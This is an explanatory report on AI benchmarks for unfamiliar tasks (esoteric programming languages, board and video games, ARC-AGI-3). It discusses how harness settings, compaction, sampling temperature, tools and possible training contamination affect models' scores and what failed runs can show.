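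A model can write its solution to any of these problems in Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, or in one of five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as puzzles or jokes. All five are Turing-complete, so programs in them can in principle compute anything a Python program can. The table lists the number of public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub tagged with each language's name, and the most problems any model solved in that language under any of the test's conditions.

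| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects | Most problems solved, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Instructions resembling English and algebra | 684,596 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that move along a row of cells and change their values by one | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks, with all other characters ignored | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Symbols on a grid, where some symbols change the direction of reading | 86 | 9 |
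| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | Dialogue between characters in a play | 11 | 2 |

Python therefore has about 340 times as many tagged projects as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. Tag counts are only a proxy for the amount of training data, which the developers of the leading models keep secret. Sharma and Chopra also argue that companies have little reason to train models on the esoteric languages, because almost nobody uses them for work. That argument is a little weaker now that they have published the problems and test cases, because a public benchmark gives developers a reason to do well on it.

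The five models tested were GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and the Chinese models Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. In the basic condition, a model received the language's full documentation and a problem description, and had to reply with only a program. A program counted as correct only if its output matched the expected output exactly on all six test inputs.

The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in an esoteric language was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, or nine problems, all of them easy. No model solved a medium, hard or extra-hard problem in any of the five esoteric languages under any condition.

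### What examples and feedback added

Adding three solved programs to the prompt made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the individual scores they print give an average gain of only about 0.25 points. Their statistical test showed no reliable difference between prompts with and without the examples. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a model could combine operations it had practised separately, but three short programs are probably too little practice for a language in which every construction is unfamiliar.

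Feedback helped more. In one condition, the harness ran the model's program and returned the error message or the difference between the actual and expected output. The model could then revise its program, for up to five rounds in all. Across all models and languages, this raised the average score from 1.3% to 2.3%. With feedback, GPT-5.4 solved nine problems in Befunge-98 instead of two.

A model given five tries with feedback might improve through luck alone, so a useful comparison is repeated attempts without feedback. With eight independent attempts at each problem, GPT-5.4 solved seven problems in Befunge-98 and three in Brainfuck. With feedback and at most five attempts, it solved nine in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck. The differences are small, and the researchers used a more random setting for the independent attempts, but the model seemed to get some information from the errors.

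Two procedures more elaborate than plain feedback did worse. One added a second copy of the model as a critic, which read the failed program and the interpreter's output and explained what had gone wrong. The other divided the work between a planner, a programmer and a critic. Their average scores were 1.5% and 1.6%. Sharma and Chopra suggest that a critic unfamiliar with the language adds noise to an error message that was already precise.

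### Two kinds of failure

In the basic condition, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the language's syntax rules and never ran, even though the model had documentation that included those rules. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, which the test's interpreter rejected. In Shakespeare, it let characters speak before they had come on stage.

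In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of the model's programs had invalid syntax. Between 35% and 60% ran to the end but gave the wrong answer. The model usually had the right general approach but translated it into code incorrectly, such as by moving one cell too far along the row in Brainfuck or sending the interpreter the wrong way at a fork in the Befunge-98 grid.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to scarce training data. They say a model must see a certain amount of a language before it can write valid programs, and more before it can write correct ones. Their project counts don't fit this explanation well. Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problem in Whitespace, and scores were highest in Befunge-98. Brainfuck has over twenty times as many projects as Befunge-98 but lower scores. Five languages are too few to show a firm pattern,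 but something other than scarcity must account for part of the difference.

### Are these languages hard for everyone?

The design of the languages is the most obvious possible explanation. Brainfuck has no command for addition. To add two cells, a program repeatedly lowers one by 1 and raises the other by 1 until the first reaches zero. It also reads input one character at a time, so to add 27 and 15, it must turn the characters "2" and "7" into a number, do the same for 15, and then turn the sum back into characters. Python does all of this in one short line. Befunge-98 has built-in commands for arithmetic and for reading whole numbers, which may explain why the models did better in it despite its rarity.

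Turing-completeness guarantees that each of the 80 problems can be solved in every language, but the solution may be longer or harder to find in some languages than in others. A person would also find the problems harder in Brainfuck than in Python, even though the required output is the same. Sharma and Chopra accept that scarce training data and syntax that is "deliberately exotic by design" both contribute to the lower scores in esoteric languages. The gap of 89 percentage points between Python and the best esoteric score combines these two effects, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

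Two comparisons help to separate the causes. Sharma and Chopra describe earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a rare language closely related to Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples can therefore help with a rare language if it resembles a common one. On ConvexBench, which tests whether models can judge if a function is convex, leading models' scores fell from nearly 1 for functions with two nested layers to about 0.2 for those with 100. A long chain of exact steps is difficult for a model even in standard notation, and a Brainfuck program is a very long chain of such steps.

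A cleaner test would replace Brainfuck's eight symbols with eight new ones and change nothing else. Any further drop in the score would be due to unfamiliarity. A second test would train one copy of a small model on Python and another on the same amount of Befunge-98, which would show how hard each language is when neither is rare in the training data.

The error messages also weaken this objection, at least for the syntax failures. A language's difficulty can explain why a model fails to write an Unlambda program that finds the longest increasing sequence, but it poorly explains why a model puts visible characters in a Whitespace program, since the rule against them is simple and stated in the documentation.

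### Five attempts and no workshop

The test conditions also differed from those in which people learn a programming language. A programmer new to Brainfuck would write dozens of small trial programs, perhaps one that only prints a digit, before trying to solve anything. The models in EsoLang-Bench could only submit complete solutions, at most five times, and could not run experiments of their own. Each response also had to fit into 32,000 tokens, which is plenty for a program but may constrain a model that reasons at length first, if the limit includes the reasoning.

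Sharma and Chopra did not test a full coding agent, which has a workspace where it can write files and run programs as often as needed. Such an agent might avoid the unfamiliar language almost entirely. It could write a Python translator that turns simple instructions such as "add these two cells" into Brainfuck, test each instruction once, and then use those instructions to solve all 80 problems. It would still have to produce correct Brainfuck for each instruction, but there would be few of them, and running them in the interpreter would expose any mistake. A high score obtained this way would be a real success for the agent, but little evidence of the model's ability to write Brainfuck directly.

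The scores are also dated. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by October at least four newer models had followed: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The 11.2% comes from early-2026 models working under tight limits, so it doesn't show what the best agents could do with these languages at the end of the year.

### Learning a board game by playing it

EsoLang-Bench gives a model a few minutes with an unfamiliar task. The research group Epoch AI gave models much longer, to find out whether they improve with practice. Its test, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision isn't a great disadvantage.

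In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and can achieve up to 21 objectives. It has the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards and a map, but must discover the objectives itself. In the standard version, the model plays ten times and its score is the better of its last two games, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

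The model's weights stay fixed throughout. When its input reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, the system replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. This happens several times in each game. The model can carry what it learns from one game to the next only through these summaries or through notes it writes in its own files.

In July 2026, Ou and Burnham reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about as well at the end of 30 games as at the beginning. All three scored far below an experienced human player, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, though Ou and Burnham guessed that most people playing for the first time would do worse than the models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from the year before, but only because they started from a higher level.

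Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. In most games, an attack costs the player health points. In *Earthborne Rangers* it removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who takes a lot of fatigue therefore has less time to do anything else. Ou and Burnham's figures fit a simple formula, in which a 24-card deck loses one card per round in normal play and $f$ more to fatigue:

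$$\text{rounds per day} = \frac{24}{1+f}.$$

The expert took 0.6 fatigue per round and so had 15 rounds a day. Random play took 3.5 and had 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and had 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert. Both models tended to pursue objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were adding to their fatigue, and they still did so after 30 games.

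The models also experimented very little. Before each game, the player builds a deck, and the best deck may make twice as many objectives possible as the worst. Counting only the main choices, there are $4\times4\times2=32$ types of deck. A sensible player with many practice games would try a good number of them. Every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some used only one type in all of them.

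Ou and Burnham then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This suggests that poor notes were only part of the problem, since the models also made limited use of good ones. A later version of the guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

### Epoch's explanation, and an audit

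Ou and Burnham concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". They thought focused training could probably improve performance on games like this one, and that AI companies hadn't made it a priority.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because Epoch couldn't access or vary the training data. Operating settings can also change the scores considerably. When Epoch later compared two compaction limits, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the shorter limit of 250,000 tokens than with one near its maximum, a difference of nearly three objectives. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the shorter limit. But the games in the July report had already used the shorter limit, which also suited Opus 4.8 better, so this setting doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did poorly. Ou and Burnham acknowledged that a different setup might improve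 play, though a few informal trials with code execution and with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex had brought no significant improvement.

Epoch AI hired an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark. The auditors praised it as a game but had doubts about it as a test of learning. They found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes about particular games instead of lessons for the next one. They recommended that Epoch make the agents reorganise their notes regularly and warn them before each compaction. Epoch declined because it considers keeping useful notes without being told to part of the ability it wants to measure. It agreed that the test probably doesn't reveal the most that models could learn.

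Epoch added a better measure of learning, because a newer model's higher score can mean that it learns more or only that it plays better from the start. Epoch also runs each model for just two games and tells it that both count. The learning score is the ten-game result minus the two-game result. If a model achieves 12 objectives in the ten-game run and 10 in the two-game run, its learning score is two objectives. The laboratory in the earlier example could test its agent for learning in much the same way.

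At the time of the July audit, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the longer run in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. Epoch observed that the more capable models took better notes.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Presumably they were the first to do so in the standard setting, given Opus 5.5's earlier gain.

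### How the models compare with people

For the comparison with humans, Epoch recruited only 15 people, in July and August 2026, from its staff's personal and professional networks. Some already knew the game, and two dropped out early. The other 13 played for up to 60 hours through a text interface that gave them the same information as the models. They earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

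Epoch had to measure human learning slightly differently, because a person who has played ten games can't then play two more as a beginner. It subtracted each person's best result in the first two games from their best result in the two that counted. People knew that their first games wouldn't count and might not have tried as hard in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch read the records and found no one who had played the early games carelessly. Any exaggeration would make the models look worse by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the finding that they have come close to matching people.

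A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as learning the game. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a sudden leap, with a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It did this by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's planning, including managing fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card too, but none had worked out how to get the most from it, although the best human player had.

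Epoch has since banned the card because it wants to measure a broad ability to learn, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, though finding the trick was also an achievement, and an employer might value a new worker who found one. A model that wins with one card may have learned very little about the rest of the game and could do badly without that card. Epoch checked several other leading models and found that the ban hardly affected their scores, so it did not rerun most of the older models.

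Even substantial learning scores don't settle what role training played. The models improved during the test with their weights fixed, so they must have used what happened in earlier games. But the skill of keeping good notes over many hours may itself come from training on long tasks, perhaps including games. If so, Ou and Burnham were right about the cause, and the companies have since supplied the missing training. More general improvements in reasoning could also have produced the same gains, and nobody outside the companies can tell which did, because the training data is closed.

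### A game with a new sequel

Epoch's second test uses *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of enemies. The models have to operate the game on a screen and play for a long time without help. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that the best models went within months from barely beating the game to winning over 90% of the time at the easiest setting.

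Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% at the hardest, and the other models won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85%.

*Slay the Spire* is nearly ten years old, and the models have learned a lot about it, so high scores might reflect advice from the internet more than skill. Epoch therefore tested them on *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, twice its rate in the original. But that setting is easier than the original's hardest, and top human players win about 95% of their games on it. Relative to those players, Astra did no worse in the sequel than in the original, which is some evidence that it wasn't just relying on what people had written about the older game.

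The sequel is only a mild test, however, because it is another deck-building game with the same basic idea. A model trained on years of discussion of the original will start with good general advice. In the cyclone experiments, the closer parallel is forecasting strong storms in a different ocean rather than storms stronger than any on record. *Earthborne Rangers* differs more, although it is also a card game with written rules.

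### How quickly the results date

Ou and Burnham reported in July that AI doesn't get better at the game with practice. By October several models did, and before the end of the year Ou reported that AI learns from practice almost as much as humans. On *Slay the Spire*, models went from struggling to near-certain victory at the base setting in six months. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which measures how agents learn in long tasks with realistic feedback, finds that their learning speed has doubled roughly every three months. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra completed levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

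A failure on one of these tests applies only to the model and harness tested, at the time of the test. It is more informative if researchers can explain it, because others can then check whether a newer model still makes the same mistakes. Ou and Burnham, for example, traced low scores to fatigue and a lack of experiments.

Epoch revised EBR-bench three times between July and September 2026. It changed how it calculates the score, how much text the models can keep in view, what it tells them about the objectives and which cards they may use. Some of the older scores on its chart come from earlier versions, so part of the apparent progress may be due to these changes. They affect the learning scores less, since each compares two runs of the same model.

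Results on the same test can also vary widely with difficulty. Astra scored 98% at one level of a game and 17% at another. In EsoLang-Bench, models from early 2026 solved some of the easy problems but none of the other 60 in any esoteric language. A newer model could double the record of nine problems and still be unable to write a Befunge-98 program that shifts the letters of a message.

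## Experiments that change only the operating settings

When an agent fails at an unfamiliar task, running the same weights again under different settings can show whether the original settings caused the failure. The richest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive puzzles on which GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people. In 2026, several groups ran the same models on these puzzles with different harnesses, and the scores differed by tens of percentage points.

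### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, built 135 small games for the test and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player learned before.

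The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their providers' servers, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was included only if at least two of them finished it. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game, though a typical person would not finish them all.

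The score measures how few actions an agent needs. For each level, let $h$ be the number of actions taken by the middle-ranked person among those who finished it, and $a$ the number the agent took. The agent's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. An unfinished level earns nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

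Because of the squaring, an agent that halves its actions quadruples its score. The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that passed only the first of five levels, using every action allowed, would score about 0.27% on that game. A score below 1% can therefore include some success, and a tripled score does not mean the agent solved three times as much.

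### From under 1% to 7.8%

At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. All of them ran in the same plain harness, which provided no tools. Its prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examines 160 recorded runs and attributes the scores to the models' reasoning. The models would notice that a key rotated an object but not work out what the rotation was for. They mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves playing them that way. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of one game with a wrong theory of what a click did, then failed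 on the second level, where the theory no longer worked. GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea and then went back to guessing what sort of game it was playing.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record on the semi-private games to 7.8%. OpenAI was still puzzled that the score was so low, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a different harness.

### Keeping the reasoning and summarising the past

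OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low scores to the harness. The model reasons privately before each move, but the harness deleted this reasoning after the move. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them.

The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the conversation. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 grids fit. Games can last much longer than that. In one of the May runs, Opus 4.7 discovered a new rule at its 227th step.

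OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning in the conversation and summarised older material (compaction) instead of deleting it. With no change to its weights, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model had solved more than the first level, Sol finished all six levels.

OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change. It says that keeping the reasoning made the model faster and more consistent, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch every turn, and that compaction helped it preserve what it had learned over longer runs. The squared score also makes the gain look larger. If Sol had finished the same levels with 41% fewer actions, its score would still have risen from 13.3% to 38.3%. The game with six finished levels shows that part of the gain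 came from solving more levels.

The 38.3% is not comparable with Sol's official 7.8%, because the two scores come from different games. It is unclear which way to adjust for the difference, because the foundation's April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes this mistake by comparing Sol's 38.3% on public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's model scored in ARC Prize's official test. A better reference point is OpenAI's estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

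The experiment also casts doubt on part of the May analysis. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning would probably drop a good idea and start guessing again, as GPT-5.5 did. But lost reasoning can't explain Opus 4.7's mistaken theory of the click, because that theory was wrong from the start and a better memory would only have preserved it.

These settings mattered so much partly because of how the models were trained. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and with summaries of long conversations. A harness that deletes the reasoning puts the model in conditions unlike those of its training, a distribution shift in the settings. A model trained to play from short written notes might have lost much less performance.

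### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. The other harness, the provider adapter, also kept the model's hidden reasoning and used compaction. The table gives the score and the total cost, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

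| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the harness had a larger effect than any change in reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. At maximum effort with the adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times as fast.

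With the standard harness, raising the effort setting from low to maximum more than tripled the score and cut the cost by nearly a third, presumably because a model that plans well needs fewer turns.

The exception is at the bottom of the table, where the model scored twice as high with reasoning off as it did at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is that the standard harness carries forward the model's written reply and not its hidden reasoning. With reasoning off, the model may work through the problem in its reply, where it can use the result on the next turn. At low effort, some of that work may move into the hidden reasoning and be lost before the next turn. With the adapter, which keeps both, the model scored slightly higher at low effort than with reasoning off.

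More effort made no clear difference with the adapter. Astra scored best at high effort and slightly worse at the two levels above. These differences are too small to interpret, because ARC Prize reports only one run for each setting. Extra reasoning can also raise the overall score without helping on every problem. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives results for ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. On the semi-private puzzles, Opus 5 scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum. Yet it solved some of the 120 public puzzles at high effort but not at maximum.

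### Which score measures the model

News coverage of Astra's launch often compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two models used different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. It also argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This distinction is weaker than it sounds because, as TNW also notes, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on.

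ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a shared, minimal interface lets people compare companies' models, and that a truly general system should be able to cope with it. OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings people actually work with.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, took a position between these in July. According to The Decoder, Chollet rejected harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. Chollet acknowledged that this could give some providers an advantage, but considered that acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

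By December, the choice of harness affected the ranking of the leading models as well as their scores. In the next table, all the standard scores, and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page doesn't list the harness, but it was probably the provider's, because the score is far above the model's standard result.

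| Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable and Argon score almost the same with their providers' settings but 31 points apart with the standard harness. Giving every model the same interface therefore disadvantages some models more than others. The standard harness favours models that write good notes in their visible replies, which is a useful skill but only one part of learning an unfamiliar game.

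Results from either harness depend on the harness as well as the weights. The standard harness is better for judging whether Astra improved on Sol, because both models were tested with it. But it underestimates the most that Astra's weights can do, because Astra showed far more ability with the adapter, which added no information about the games.

### Whether the harness or the training supplied the answer

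A harness can supply knowledge of the task. To demonstrate this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made, so its score does not measure a model's ability. By contrast, retained reasoning and compaction supply no information about grids, levels or goals.

Other harnesses are harder to classify. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that models can read the grids well enough to win, and that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% score is good evidence that models can read the grids. The two results are weaker evidence about unseen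 games, because neither game is among the three that the paper lists as available to the builders, and the harness apparently carried over to one of them.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema that makes the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and then use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. The same weights had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

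Schema tells the model how to look for a game's rules, which is part of what the benchmark is meant to test, though the model still has to discover the rules themselves. Schema's developers could also study the public games while designing it, so a test on the hidden games would be more convincing.

Training could also supply knowledge of the task. The foundation describes how a company might do this without obtaining the hidden tasks. A model generates a huge number of similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. With enough of these puzzles, almost any hidden one will resemble something from training. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code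 for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games different in kind from the public ones. But companies had just over five months between the launch and Astra's release to build their own practice games. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol with the standard harness. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from such practice, because Astra's training data are closed. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. This would fit a gain mostly in game-like tasks, but the index uses other tests and might also miss a broader improvement in learning.

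None of this can explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because whatever Astra learned from practising on games was in its weights with both harnesses.

### Context length

The official harness lost information because its context was too short for a long game. A longer context would help, but OpenAI notes that a fuller context can slightly impair a model's performance. Deleting only the oldest messages keeps the context almost full for most of a long game, whereas compaction regularly frees up space.

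The best length also varies between models. In Epoch AI's board-game test, compacting earlier helped GPT-5.5 by about as much as it hurt Claude Fable 5. A summary frees space but may leave out something the model needs later, and models presumably differ in how well they write summaries and handle long inputs.

Some systems avoid this trade-off by keeping the record outside the context. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the ARC Prize paper competition with a system that stores everything the model has seen and done, and lets it search this history with code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses about a game with short series of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and any reusable programs in files, which remain available after the context is replaced. The record of rejected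 hypotheses could be especially valuable, because without it an agent may test the same wrong idea again.

### Randomness and repeated attempts

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then usually picks one at random. The sampling temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

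$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a game offers two moves at each turn, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to about 99%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 75%. The chance of making 20 right moves in a row is about 78% at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 0.3% at 2. More randomness therefore makes the model less likely to complete a long series of moves that it mostly gets right.

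A higher temperature can help when the model prefers a wrong idea. Suppose the model gives the right theory of a game a probability of 10%. In ten independent attempts, the chance of trying that theory at least once is 65% at a temperature of 1. It falls to about 12% at 0.5, because nearly every attempt repeats the same mistake, and rises to 94% at 2. The best temperature therefore depends on how many attempts the agent has and whether it can recognise a success. In ARC-AGI-3, reaching the next level clearly signals success.

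Repeated attempts can also inflate a score. Zeng and colleagues ran Sol once at its second-highest reasoning effort, reran it at the highest effort on any game where it had scored below 80, and kept the better result. If every run on a game were equally likely to score 40 or 90, a single run would average 65. Rerunning after a low score would raise the average to 77.5, even though the agent played no better. The rule can't account for most of the gap between 38.3% and 95.35%, because a rerun can raise a score only if one of the runs goes well. But because of the rule, a user should expect less than 95.35% from one run.

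### Tools

ARC Prize tests models without tools unless it states otherwise. It rules out web search in particular because a search could reveal the hidden tasks to outsiders.

ARC Prize also looked at what Astra did in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra began with a program that found routes. When guards appeared, it wrote one for combat, and later one that modelled moving patrols. It used another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad.

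A model that can run code can write a program to search for a route instead of working out each step in text. When it plans in text, it can make an error at any step, whereas a correct search program carries out thousands of steps reliably. The model still has to discover the rules that go into the program. If it misunderstands how a patrol moves, the program can return a route that runs into the guards.

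With tools and files, smaller models can also do well on these games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Frieder's agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. By comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored at most 5.81% in ARC Prize's official tests.

The comparison is suggestive, but the models, games and settings all differ. Frieder also removed parts of the model to fit it on the available hardware, and one submission used weights trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices, not to any single component.

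### Time and money

The competition allowed Frieder's agent nine hours on a single graphics processor to play 55 games, an average of less than ten minutes per game. Much of the engineering therefore went into speed. Frieder stored most of the model's numbers in three bits each, added a small helper model that drafts the next tokens for the main model to check, and saved the state of each session so that the agent didn't have to process its whole history again after every tool call. Storing numbers in fewer bits can make a model slightly less accurate, but under a fixed time limit, a faster model can still score higher because it gets further in each game.

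The designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes, so an agent never loses a level by thinking for a long time. In a real-time game, if a guard moves one cell per second and the model thinks for ten seconds, the model's plan relies on a position that is ten cells out of date. The same weights might then score lower at maximum effort than at low effort, the reverse of the order in the standard-harness column of Astra's table.

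Long reasoning causes practical problems even in turn-based tests. ARC Prize finds that requests time out more often at higher effort levels, and sometimes it can't complete a test at all. Its policy also limits each run to $10,000. Each of Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost more than $17,000, so strictly enforcing that limit would have cut them short and probably lowered the scores, without any change to the model.

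### What a failed run can establish

Saying that a model's weights can't solve a task means that they would fail under every possible setting. One success refutes this, provided the setting didn't supply the answer, but one failure does little to support it. In July 2026, anyone who took Sol's 13.3% on the public games as the limit of its weights would have underestimated that limit by at least 25 points.

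Failures are stronger evidence of a model's limits when researchers have tried more settings, and stronger still when there is an explanation of why no setting could help. The proof about long chains of arrows gives such an explanation for a model that must answer at once, but not for one that can write out its steps. Nobody has a comparable proof for ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a game both with and without the Duke harness, which is evidence against those two arrangements, but a harness like Schema might have given a different result.

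An agent's current settings limit what its user gets from it, even if the same weights could do more under other settings. A company that connected Gemini 4 Argon to unfamiliar software through something like the standard harness might get much less from it than one would expect from the 97.5% result. If the laboratory's harness deleted old reasoning, its agent could lose its record of why the program starts reading four bytes later and introduce the same error again.

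Such a fault is easy to miss. OpenAI investigated Sol's low score because it seemed inconsistent with the model's other achievements, and the company had the staff to rebuild the harness. A laboratory whose agent converts files badly may have no other result to compare against, and could easily blame the model unless it runs the same files under a second setting.

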